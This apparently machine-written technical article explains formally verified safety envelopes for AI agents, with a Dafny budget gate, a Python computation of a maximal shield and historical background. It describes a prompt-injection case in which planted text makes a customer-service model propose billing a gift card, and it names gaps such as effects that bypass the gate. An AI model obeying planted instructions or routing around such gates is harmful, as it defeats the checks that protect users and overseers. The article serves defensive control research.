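# Formally verified safety envelopes for AI agents

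## What a verified safety envelope is

A safety envelope is a limit on what an AI agent can do, enforced by a component outside the agent. The envelope is formally verified when a computer has checked a mathematical proof that nothing the agent chooses to do can take the system past the limit. The proof does not cover the agent itself, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

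For example, a shop might let a language model handle customer service by calling the shop's software to look up orders, arrange exchanges and settle price differences. A customer asks for an exchange. An attacker has planted an instruction in the data the model reads, telling it to bill the price difference to a certain gift card, and the model proposes that payment without asking the customer. A small program between the model and the shop's software checks whether the customer has confirmed the exchange and whether the card is on the customer's account. Neither is true, so the program refuses the request. The model then asks the customer, the customer confirms on a trusted screen, and the program lets the corrected request through.

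In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe this exchange and the program they built to police it. They wrote its rules in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. The model never writes rules, proofs or approval records, so a claim in its output that the customer has already agreed has no effect. A similar program in *NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's messages.

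Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the program admits satisfies the written policy. The model therefore cannot cause a change the policy forbids, provided that the program reads the true state of the shop's records and that every call that matters passes through the program. The proof does not establish those two conditions, so people have to build the surrounding system to meet them.

### Agent, shield and envelope

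The agent is the component that proposes actions, and the proof does not assume that those actions are safe. It may be a neural network, a language model with tools or, in some systems, a human pilot. The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as a road or a company's database. A state describes the environment at one moment, in as much detail as the safety question requires, and an action is one thing the agent can ask for. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual loop, in which the agent picks an action at each time step, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation of the new state. A trace is the step-by-step record of such a run.

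The shield sits between the agent and its environment. It checks each proposed action against the envelope, then allows, blocks or replaces the action. A shield that decides on software actions before they take effect is also called a gate.

The envelope consists of the states the system must stay in and the actions permitted in each. Sankar and colleagues mention an agent that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70 more. If *s* is the amount spent so far, the envelope contains the states with 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 100, and in state *s* it permits any payment *a* with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 100 − *s*. At *s* = 60, the largest permitted payment is 40. The shield therefore blocks the payment of 70, or replaces it with 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

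Payments are an easy case because refusing one leaves the account unchanged, whereas a moving car keeps moving when a command is refused. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. An envelope for the car must exclude every state from which a collision is unavoidable, so it is smaller than the set of states that look acceptable. Much of the technical work goes into finding this smaller set and proving that no permitted step leaves it. The proof uses an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves.

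Control engineers named the region between normal operation and harm long before anyone shielded a neural network. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) divided the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states (those that bring damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are neither. They defined the safety margin as the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states, like a person's distance from the edge of a cliff.

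### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced a distinction that largely determines what a shield can achieve. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the trace already contains the violation, and no continuation can undo it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the examples of a water tank whose level must never drop below one litre and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. "The customer eventually receives the goods" is a liveness property. No finite beginning of a trace can refute it, because the goods may still arrive later.

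A shield can monitor a run only as it unfolds and can interfere only with the next step. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a mechanism that monitors a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. In one of his examples, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing.

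A deadline such as "delivery within ten steps" is a safety property, because a tenth step that passes without delivery is a definite bad event. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop the count of steps by halting the program, but it cannot stop the clock, so a deadline in seconds may be a safety property that no such monitor can enforce.

A weakness of safety properties is that a system that does nothing often satisfies them. For example, a gate that refuses every payment never exceeds a budget. For this reason, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, require minimum interference as well as correctness. Correctness means that the shield and the system it guards together always satisfy the stated properties, but proving this doesn't show that the agent can still do its job. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the system's output only when it must,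 and then as little as possible.

### What a proof adds to testing

Testing looks for failures in some of a system's traces. A proof covers every trace that a mathematical model of the system allows, including those nobody thought to test. The difference matters most where failures must be very rare. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in a billion flight hours, which would take a single aircraft about 114,000 years to fly.

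Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider it intractable to make modern autonomous systems safe by testing alone. They claim that formal verification reduces the testing burden by ruling out large classes of errors at design time. This claim is rightly modest, because a proof about a model of a car's brakes applies to the real car only as far as the model is accurate, which engineers check by testing.

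Proof matters even more when an agent reads untrusted text, because attackers look for the inputs that testers missed. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by the cases they cover. An empirical guarantee, such as one from adversarial testing, covers the inputs that testers tried. A distributional guarantee covers inputs from an assumed distribution. A universal guarantee covers every action the agent could return, and requires a proof.

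*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the usual procedure for a physical system. An engineer writes down a mathematical model of how the system moves, a control program and a safety specification, and then constructs a proof that the program preserves the specification. Several kinds of software help with this work:

- A theorem prover checks every step of a proof that a person or a search program has constructed; Lean does this for mathematics and programs in general, and KeYmaera X for control programs together with the physical motion they govern.
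- A program verifier, such as Dafny, reads source code in which the programmer has stated what each part requires and guarantees, and tries to prove automatically that the code complies.
- A model checker searches the states that a model of the system can reach for a violation of a stated property, and it may run out of time or memory on a complex design.
- An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), such as Z3, determines whether any values make a given formula about numbers or other data true.

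The tools often work together. Dafny, for instance, passes its proof obligations to Z3. In the budget example, the claim to prove is that no permitted payment takes the total above 100. The verifier uses the solver to search for a counterexample, meaning values with 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 100, 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 100 − *s* and *s* + *a* > 100. The limit on *a* implies *s* + *a* ≤ 100, so no such values exist, and this one query proves the claim for every combination of state and payment.

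### Why engineers verify the shield and leave the network alone

Researchers have proved that some agents built as neural-network controllers are themselves safe, but Hobbs and colleagues observe that rigorous guarantees are often impossible because such systems are complex and keep changing.

The most obvious obstacle to checking a language model directly is its size. Sankar and colleagues wrote rules for retail, airline and telecom customer service in 583 lines of Lean. A person can read those lines and argue about whether they express the right policy. The five language models they tested under those rules have from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, far too many for anyone to check this way.

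Developers also replace networks, while the rules about payments stay much the same. Hobbs and colleagues write that with a shield in place, safety verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. Bloem and colleagues add that a customer without the source code for another company's component cannot verify the component, but can still put a shield around it and certify the shield.

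Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this with Sha's example of a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter them, then goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the fast sorting by hand.

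Proofs about AI agents take the same approach to its limit. Moon and Varshney represent the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the declared type at any time. Verifiers call this "havoc". The proof must succeed for every possible return value, so it holds equally whether the model is well behaved, influenced by an attacker or deliberately trying to cause harm. Moon and Varshney compare the result to a reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, and to a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what raised it.

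This independence limits the guarantee. Moon and Varshney's proof covers only actions at the boundary between the agent and the outside world. It does not cover whether the model tells the truth, or effects that bypass the boundary, for instance through a bug in the operating system. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct but that the proof does not establish, such as the verifier and the wording of the policy. Hobbs and colleagues are enthusiastic about the approach but warn against treating a shield as a substitute for some confidence in the controller behind it.

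### How the idea developed

The basic design comes from backup control in industry and aviation. In 1995 Sha and colleagues described the Simplex architecture, which let operators install new control software in a running plant without making the plant depend on it. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a simpler secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747.

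Computer security independently developed a similar arrangement. In 2000, Schneider set out the theory of runtime enforcement, using small automata that follow a program's steps and stop it when it reaches a forbidden one. One such automaton prevents a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

From autumn 2014, F-16 fighters carried a system that takes over from the pilot, the untrusted agent in this case, when a crash into the ground is imminent. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then levelled the wings and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

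In 2015 Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis, in which an algorithm builds the shield from a list of safety properties. Their example is a crossing whose traffic-light controller is too complex to verify. The shield needs only three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red briefly before green switches from one road to the other.

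In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards through trial and error. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or corrects an unsafe choice, and it works during both training and use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines learning with formal proofs about a model of the environment. When the environment no longer behaves as the model predicts, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to conditions the model covers. Fulton and Platzer tested this approach on a simple model of adaptive cruise control.

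Work on language-model agents followed in 2025 and 2026. Moon and Varshney list three systems from 2025. VeriGuard verifies policy code that a model has generated, AgentSpec monitors rules at run time, and CaMeL is an interpreter that controls where information may flow. In May 2026 Moon and Varshney used Dafny to verify PocketFlow, a small agent framework. An agent framework is the software layer through which a language model acts, and to their knowledge nobody had verified one before. Sankar and colleagues' gate and the *NOMOS* gate came later that year. Each rule in *NOMOS* includes the exact sentence of the written policy that it enforces, so an auditor can compare the two.

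## The proof: safe states, steps and an inductive invariant

A proof that an envelope holds is a proof by induction. The engineer shows that the system starts inside a set of states and that no single step leads out of it. It follows that no run, however long, leaves the set. Proofs about cars, computer chips and language-model agents all use this argument. A spending limit is a simple example.

In the earlier budget example, a payment counted as spent as soon as the gate admitted it. In practice, the bank usually settles or cancels a payment some time after the agent requests it. Suppose settled spending must never exceed 100 units, and the gate admits a payment whenever settled spending plus the new amount is at most 100. The agent requests 60. Nothing has settled yet, so the gate computes 0 + 60 and admits the request. The agent requests another 60 before the bank has acted, and the gate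 again computes 0 + 60 and admits the request. Then both payments settle, and the agent has spent 120.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents ran over budget, across 21 software frameworks. Khan went looking for overruns, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are.

### The predicates and the obligations

The proof uses a handful of conditions, each of which is either true or false:

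- *Init*(*s*) means that the system may start in state *s*.
- *Safe*(*s*) means that state *s* is acceptable. In the example, settled spending is at most 100.
- *Step*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) means that action *a* can take the system from state *s* to state *s′*.
- *Env*(*s*, *s′*) means that the environment can take the system from *s* to *s′* on its own, as when the bank settles a payment.
- *Allow*(*s*, *a*) means that the gate permits action *a* in state *s*.
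- *Inv*(*s*) means that *s* belongs to the set that the system should never leave.

*Safe* comes from the requirements, and *Step* and *Env* come from knowledge of how the system behaves. The engineer is free to design *Allow* and *Inv*.

*Allow* depends on the state because a request that is harmless in one state can be harmful in another. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that uploads a report to an outside website. The monitor permits the upload at first, but refuses the identical command after the agent has copied a confidential inventory into the report.

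*Step* has to include the states that the system passes through during an action. A payment call that charged 120 and immediately refunded 20 would end at exactly 100 but would break the limit in between. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a framework for binding agents to agreed limits, requires each tool's model to cover these intermediate states.

The engineer then has to prove five statements, for all states and actions:

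- Start: *Init*(*s*) implies *Inv*(*s*).
- Agent steps: *Inv*(*s*), *Allow*(*s*, *a*) and *Step*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) together imply *Inv*(*s′*).
- Environment steps: *Inv*(*s*) and *Env*(*s*, *s′*) together imply *Inv*(*s′*).
- Safety: *Inv*(*s*) implies *Safe*(*s*).
- Fallback: in every state that satisfies *Inv*, the gate permits at least one action that the system can actually carry out.

A condition that meets the start and step obligations is an inductive invariant. *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (Lamport, 2018) gives the start, step and safety conditions for systems in general, with a single relation for all steps. A shield also needs the fallback, because it must do something when it refuses an action.

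The proof is by induction over the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on of any run. The start obligation gives *Inv*(*s*₀). Now suppose that *Inv*(*sₙ*) holds. The next step is either an action that the gate permits or a step of the environment, and in both cases the matching obligation gives *Inv*(*sₙ*₊₁). *Inv* therefore holds in every state of the run, and by the safety obligation so does *Safe*. The same argument covers refusals, because when the gate refuses an action it carries out the fallback, which is itself a permitted action.

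The agent-step obligation is conditional, so it is automatically true of an action for which the model contains no next state. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require "enabledness", meaning that the model must contain at least one outcome for the proposed call. Otherwise, a call that the model does not cover would pass the check, and the gate would run it with no guarantee about its effects. The fallback obligation includes the words "can actually carry out" for the same reason.

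### Why the agent's internals drop out

The agent-step obligation covers every action of the declared type, however the agent chose it. Moon and Varshney make this precise by treating an agent as any function from the history so far to a next action. This includes agents with memory, which use the history, and agents that learn during the run, since what they have learned depends on what has happened. A random agent becomes an ordinary function once its coin tosses are fixed, and the argument applies to every possible outcome of the tosses. A malicious agent is a function that picks the most damaging permitted action. Each of these agents produces some sequence of actions, and the induction covers every sequence.

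"Every action" includes actions that no sensible agent would propose. Suppose the payment type allows negative amounts, and the gate checks that settled spending, pending payments and the new amount total at most 100. An agent could request −50 and then 150, and both would pass because 0 − 50 + 150 = 100. If the bank settles the 150 payment first, settled spending is 150. A verifier would report this failure. The simplest fix is to declare amounts as natural numbers. The software that turns the model's text into a typed action must then reject −50, and Moon and Varshney count that software in the trusted base.

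The proof assumes much more about the environment than about the agent. If the bank could charge any amount at any time, no gate could keep the account within a limit, so the engineer has to specify what the environment may do. Ciliberto and colleagues give the examples of a price that can move by at most a given amount per minute, mail that may arrive and a hotel that may cancel. In the budget example, the bank may settle or cancel a pending payment but may not charge anything else. A monthly account fee of 1 unit would break this assumption. With 40 settled and 60 pending, the fee would bring the eventual total to 101. The engineer would have to add the fee to *Env* and keep enough of the budget free to pay it.

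### Strengthening the invariant

With the faulty gate, *Safe* is not itself an inductive invariant. The start obligation holds because nothing has settled yet, and the agent-step obligation holds because a request adds a pending payment without changing the settled total. The environment obligation fails because a solver finds a state in which 60 has settled and 60 is pending. This state satisfies *Safe*, but when the bank settles the second payment, the total becomes 120. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction, meaning that it satisfies the proposed invariant but can lead in one step to a state that does not.

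This counterexample is evidence of a real bug, because an agent can reach the state by requesting 60 twice. The gate has to count payments that are still pending. Let *reserved* be the sum of the pending payments, and let the gate admit a payment *q* only if settled + reserved + *q* ≤ 100. The gate then refuses the second request, because 0 + 60 + 60 > 100.

The proof still fails with the same counterexample. With 60 settled and 60 pending, *Safe* holds, but the next settlement breaks it. The repaired gate never reaches this state. The query includes it anyway, because it checks a single step from every state that satisfies the invariant. *Safe* is now true in every reachable state, but it is not inductive.

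The engineer then strengthens the invariant by adding a condition that excludes the counterexample. The condition settled + reserved ≤ 100 excludes it because 60 + 60 is more than 100. But if the program stores *reserved* as a separate number, as a real ledger might, the solver can find a new counterexample with 50 settled, a payment of 60 pending, and *reserved* equal to 0. When the bank settles the payment, the total becomes 110. The starting state is also unreachable, because the gate increases *reserved* whenever it adds a pending payment, but the invariant does not yet include that fact. Once the engineer adds the condition that *reserved* equals the sum of the pending payments, every obligation holds.

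In Dafny, the model and its two step obligations look roughly like this:

```dafny
datatype State  = State(settled: int, reserved: int, pending: seq<nat>)
datatype Action = Request(q: nat) | Stop

function Sum(p: seq<nat>): nat {
  if p == [] then 0 else p[0] + Sum(p[1..])
}

predicate Init(s: State) { s == State(0, 0, []) }
predicate Safe(s: State) { s.settled <= 100 }
predicate Inv(s: State) {
  s.reserved == Sum(s.pending) && s.settled + s.reserved <= 100
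}

predicate Allow(s: State, a: Action) {
  match a
  case Request(q) => s.settled + s.reserved + q <= 100
  case Stop       => true
}

predicate Step(s: State, a: Action, s': State) {
  match a
  case Request(q) => s' == State(s.settled, s.reserved + q, s.pending + [q])
  case Stop       => s' == s
}

predicate Env(s: State, s': State) {
  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s.pending| && (
    var q    := s.pending[i];
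    var rest := s.pending[..i] + s.pending[i+1..];
    s' == State(s.settled + q, s.reserved - q, rest) ||  // bank settles q
    s' == State(s.settled,     s.reserved - q, rest))    // bank cancels q
}

lemma AgentStep(s: State, a: Action, s': State)
  requires Inv(s) && Allow(s, a) && Step(s, a, s')
  ensures  Inv(s')

lemma EnvironmentStep(s: State, s': State)
  requires Inv(s) && Env(s, s')
  ensures  Inv(s')
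```

The word `requires` introduces what a lemma assumes, and `ensures` introduces what it concludes. A complete file would also contain the start, safety and fallback lemmas and a short proof that removing *q* from a list lowers its sum by *q*. The arithmetic for each kind of step is simple:

- A request adds *q* to *reserved* and to the list of pending payments, so the two still agree. *Allow* guarantees that the new total, settled + reserved + *q*, is at most 100.
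- A settlement moves *q* from *reserved* to *settled*, so their total stays the same.
- A cancellation removes *q* from *reserved*, so the total falls or, if *q* is 0, stays the same.
- Stopping changes nothing, and the gate always permits it, which gives the fallback.

Safety follows because *reserved* is a sum of natural numbers and so is never negative. If *settled* + *reserved* is at most 100, then *settled* is at most 100.

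Reserving a quantity before anyone can use it is an old technique, which Ciliberto and colleagues trace to O'Neil's 1986 escrow method for databases. In their payment ledger, the gate records a payment's spending limit before it sends the payment provider a request to issue the payment. If the gate recorded spending only when receipts arrived, the total would omit issued payments whose receipts had not arrived, as it did with the faulty gate. If a provider lets merchants exceed a limit by some tolerance, the gate must reserve that tolerance too.

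The model assumes that a cancelled payment can never settle. A timeout does not guarantee this, because the bank may have received the request and failed to reply. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for language-model agents that releases a reservation only when the operation certainly never started. When the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the runtime charges the maximum. Ciliberto and colleagues use a stricter ledger, which never removes or lowers an entry.

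The code also treats checking a request and reserving the money as one step. A program that does these separately can let two requests pass the check before it has recorded either, which makes overspending possible again. In 11 of the catalogued incidents, Khan found races of this general kind, in which an agent delegates work to several sub-agents that draw on one budget. When Khan reproduced the race, spending exceeded the limit in all 30 runs with an unlocked counter and in none of 30 with a properly locked one.

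### Counterexamples in practice

A counterexample to induction can mean that the system is faulty or that the invariant is too weak, and the failed query alone does not show which. To find out, one can search for a run from the start to the counterexample. If the property holds in every reachable state, no such run exists, because a run that reached the counterexample could take one more step and violate the property (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026, *CIll*). The invariant can exclude an unreachable counterexample and still cover every reachable state.

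Excluding states one at a time would take far too long, though. A state with 61 settled and 60 pending fails in the same way as one with 60 and 60, and so do thousands of others. A useful repair excludes all of them by what they have in common, which for the budget is that settled and pending payments together exceed 100. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition*, a 2024 paper on proofs about networks of computers, describes the standard routine, in which a person examines counterexamples one by one and adds conditions until the conditions together are inductive.

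Su and colleagues illustrate the search with a small circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders. It computes *a* + *b* and *a* + *c* in one clock cycle, then adds the missing number to each in the next. The two results should always be equal, but that property is not inductive, because a solver can start from a state where the results agree and the intermediate values do not. The proof works if we add the condition that the intermediate values in one half of the circuit have the same sum as those in the other. An engineer can write this condition in one line, but a standard algorithm that builds invariants from individual bits needs a number of clauses that grows exponentially with the width of the numbers.

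For this reason, Su and colleagues give the counterexamples to a language model and ask it to propose conditions. A model checker then tests each proposal, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. With this method they proved that two small processor designs, NERV and PicoRV32, comply with the RISC-V instruction standard, though the proofs used substitute definitions for multiplication and division. They believe earlier model checkers could not do this.

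Another response to a failed proof is *k*-induction, which assumes that the last *k* states were all safe instead of only the last one. This helps when every path to the state where the proof fails passes through an unsafe state a few steps earlier. It doesn't help with the budget, because the system can remain at 60 settled and 60 pending for any number of steps while the agent chooses *Stop*, and all of those states are safe until the bank settles the payment.

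*Formal Verification of Systems Software* (Howell and Kapritsos, 2022) draws the result as nested sets. The reachable states lie inside the inductive invariant, which lies inside the safe states. The invariant may contain unreachable states, as long as no step leads out of it. This makes proofs much easier to find, because the engineer does not need to describe the reachable states exactly.

### A fallback that costs something

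Refusing a payment costs nothing, so the budget always has a fallback. Stopping a process that is already running can use up the very thing that the limit protects, and the invariant must then keep enough in reserve. Ciliberto and colleagues work through the case of an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, *h* the longest time a shutdown can still take, and *B* the budget. The safety condition is *b* ≤ *B*, but the invariant has to be

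*b* + *r h* ≤ *B*.

Suppose the budget is 100 units, the jobs cost up to 2 units a minute, and a shutdown takes up to five minutes. Shutting down can therefore add 10 units to the bill, so it must begin before the bill passes 90. At a bill of 99, the system is still safe, but a shutdown may not finish before the bill exceeds the budget.

The invariant also holds during the shutdown. After *u* minutes, the bill has grown by at most *r u*, and the remaining shutdown time has fallen by at least *u*. The new total is therefore at most *b* + *r u* + *r*(*h* − *u*) = *b* + *r h*, which is within the budget. The same formula gives how long the controller can wait before acting. When the bill is 80, it can let the jobs run for another five minutes, because 80 + 2 × (5 + 5) = 100.

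Ciliberto and colleagues add a deadline to the same invariant, so that the controller keeps enough time as well as enough money to stop the agent. A new job has to fit within what remains after both reserves, so the agent can never use up either one.

### Conditions on a whole transition

An invariant describes only states, so a faulty gate could do harm even if every recorded state satisfied *Inv*. For example, it might refuse a payment and leave the ledger unchanged, but still send the payment to the bank.

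Moon and Varshney therefore express safety as a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on a whole transition, where *e* is the effect the gate sends to the outside world. For the budget, the condition could require that whenever *e* is a payment of *q*, the agent requested exactly *q*, the payment was within the limit in state *s*, and the ledger in state *s′* has *q* more in reserve. For a refused action, *e* must be "no effect". An ordinary state invariant is the special case in which Π ignores *a* and *e*.

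Keeping a history in the state turns many conditions on transitions into conditions on states. Moon and Varshney's verified version of PocketFlow records the files that the agent has read and the tools it has called. The verified gate emits only permitted effects and adds only those to the record, so every recorded file lies in the agent's workspace. But one cannot infer from a clean record that every effect was permitted, because the gate might not have recorded them all. Even the condition on transitions covers only effects that appear in the model. Extending it to real payments requires a proof that the running program matches the model (refinement) and the assumption that no payment bypasses the gate (complete mediation).

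### Safe and useless

A gate that permits only *Stop* meets all five obligations, but the agent can then buy nothing. An engineer can build a similar gate by accident. Ciliberto and colleagues consider an agent that can alter the system by a route outside the gate, and an engineer who includes those alterations in the model of every tool. If the alterations could break the contract during any call, no call is provably safe, so the gate rejects every call.

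The obligations set only an upper limit on what a gate may permit. The most permissive test that preserves the invariant can be calculated from *Inv* and *Step*. It permits an action exactly when every state the action can lead to satisfies *Inv*. For a payment, this gives settled + reserved + *q* ≤ 100, the test in the code. Any stricter test also meets the obligations, as long as a fallback remains. The invariant may also be stricter than necessary, and for finite models an algorithm can find the largest one.

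Sistla and colleagues order policies by permissiveness: one policy is at least as permissive as another if it allows everything the other allows. "Always deny" is at the bottom and "always allow" is at the top. Many useful policies can't be ranked against each other this way. For example, a policy that permits small payments to anybody is neither more nor less permissive than one that permits payments of any size to a single supplier. To compare such policies, developers have to count how often each one blocks legitimate work. On two sets of coding tasks, Sistla and colleagues' monitor blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, but it also blocked 2.3 per cent of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0 per cent in the other. Their Lean proofs would still hold for a monitor that blocked every harmless run.

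Reservations have a similar drawback when an action's price isn't known in advance. The price of a call to a language model depends on the length of its answer, so the gate must reserve an estimate of the maximum. Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. If each call costs 10 and the gate reserves 50, a budget of 100 permits only two calls at a time. Even if the agent makes its calls one at a time, the gate refuses the seventh, with 40 units unspent. A second estimator, which adapts to past calls, lowers the median reservation to 2.11 times the actual cost. A third is almost exact but adds between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call.

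## Computing the largest set of safe actions in finite models

In the budget example, an engineer had to find the invariant by studying one counterexample after another. If a system has finitely many states, a program can instead compute the largest invariant and derive from it a shield that allows every safe action.

The program treats safety as a game between two players. The controller (the agent together with its shield) picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows. The controller wins if the system stays in safe states forever. A controller that can win against a hostile environment is also safe in one that is not adversarial, such as an icy road.

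### The greatest fixed point

Take any set of states *S*. Its controllable predecessor, written CPre(*S*), contains every state in which the controller has at least one action that leads into *S* whatever the environment does:

CPre(*S*) = { *s* : for some action *a*, every state that can follow *s* and *a* is in *S* }.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the standard algorithm. It begins with *S*₀, the set of all safe states, and repeats one calculation:

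*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∩ CPre(*S*ₖ).

*S*₁ contains the states from which the controller can guarantee safety for one more step, *S*₂ those from which it can guarantee safety for two more, and so on. Each round can only remove states, and the model has finitely many, so eventually a round removes none. The remaining set, *W*, is the greatest fixed point of the calculation and the winning region of the game. The controller can stay safe forever from any state in *W*, and the environment can force a violation from any other state.

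*W* is therefore an inductive invariant with a fallback action in every state. The start obligation needs a separate check. If the system can start outside *W*, no shield can guarantee its safety, and the engineer has to change the system, the model or the requirement.

### A car on a short road

Suppose a car drives along a road with positions 0 to 5, at a speed from 0 to 3. In each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by the new speed. Passing position 5 is unsafe. This short Python program computes *W*:

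```python
S = {(p, v) for p in range(6) for v in range(4)}   # 24 safe states

def speeds(v):                                     # possible new speeds
    return [w for w in (v - 1, v, v + 1) if 0 <= w <= 3]

while True:
    keep = {(p, v) for (p, v) in S
            if any((p + w, w) in S for w in speeds(v))}
    if keep == S:
        break
    S = keep                                       # ends with 20 states
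```

The first round removes (5, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 3), because even the hardest braking takes the car off the road from these states. At speed 2, braking still moves the car one position, from 5 to 6, and at speed 3 it moves the car two positions. The second round removes (3, 3), because braking there leads to (5, 2), which the first round removed, and any other choice takes the car off the road immediately. The third round removes nothing, so 20 of the 24 states remain.

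| Speed | Position 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | stays | stays | stays | round 2 | round 1 | round 1 |
| 2 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | round 1 |
| 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 0 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |

A formula describes the same set. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed *v* moves *v* − 1 positions, then *v* − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to *v*(*v* − 1)/2. The invariant is

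position + *v*(*v* − 1)/2 ≤ 5.

Choosing a new speed *w* moves the car *w* positions, and the car then needs another *w*(*w* − 1)/2 positions to stop. The shield therefore permits *w* exactly when position + *w*(*w* + 1)/2 ≤ 5.

The car has 51 possible actions across the 20 remaining states, and the shield permits 36 of them. Seven of the 15 blocked actions would take the car past position 5 immediately, so a simple collision check would catch them. The other eight would leave the car on the road but going too fast to stop in time. For example, a car at position 2 that keeps a speed of 3 reaches position 5 and overshoots in the next step.

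So far, the environment has had no choices. Suppose the road may be icy, so that a moving car can slide one position further than its speed. The environment could choose a slide in every step, so the shield has to leave room for all of them, and only 17 states remain. If instead the brakes can fail in any step and leave the speed unchanged, only the six states with a stationary car remain, and the shield never lets the car move. The engineer could assume that the brakes never fail twice in a row, which requires the state to record whether they failed in the previous step, or could accept a small probability of a crash and use a probabilistic shield.

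### Why no correct shield can permit more

A shield is correct if it keeps the system safe and always leaves at least one action. Let *J* be the set of states that the system can reach under some correct shield. These states are all safe, so *J* lies inside *S*₀. In each state of *J*, some correct shield permits an action, and every outcome of that action is also in *J*. Suppose that *J* lies inside *S*ₖ. An action that keeps the system in *J* then keeps it in *S*ₖ, so the next round removes no state of *J*, and *J* lies inside *S*ₖ₊₁. By induction, *J* lies inside *W*. A correct shield therefore never permits an action that might lead out of *W*, and the shield built from *W* permits all other actions.

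Corsi and colleagues note that this unique most permissive shield exists for safety requirements but not for others, such as liveness. Suppose the car must eventually reach position 5. A correct shield may let it wait ten steps or a thousand, but not forever. For any limit one correct shield sets on the wait, another can set a higher one, so no correct shield is the most permissive.

A shield is "most permissive" only relative to its model. It blocks an action if any modelled outcome is bad, even if the real environment never produces that outcome. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield with no further information has to do this. For every action their shield blocks, there is an environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far where the action leads to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the agent does afterwards.

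### From a temporal-logic rule to a game

Some rules concern the order of events, so the current position or level alone is not enough to tell whether the system has obeyed them. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in whenever the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the rule is

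G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A program translates the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that records how long the valve has kept its setting. A second automaton describes how the water level can change. The game runs both automata at once, so each game state combines one state from each.

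The result has 602 states. One represents all rule violations, and another represents all observations that contradict the model. The algorithm counts a contradiction as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that the model describes. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the real tank running dry if it springs a leak and loses 3 litres a second.

The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres if the valve closes for three seconds. The rules don't include the limits of 93 and 4 litres; the algorithm derived them by computing the levels each action could lead to.

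### Before or after the agent chooses

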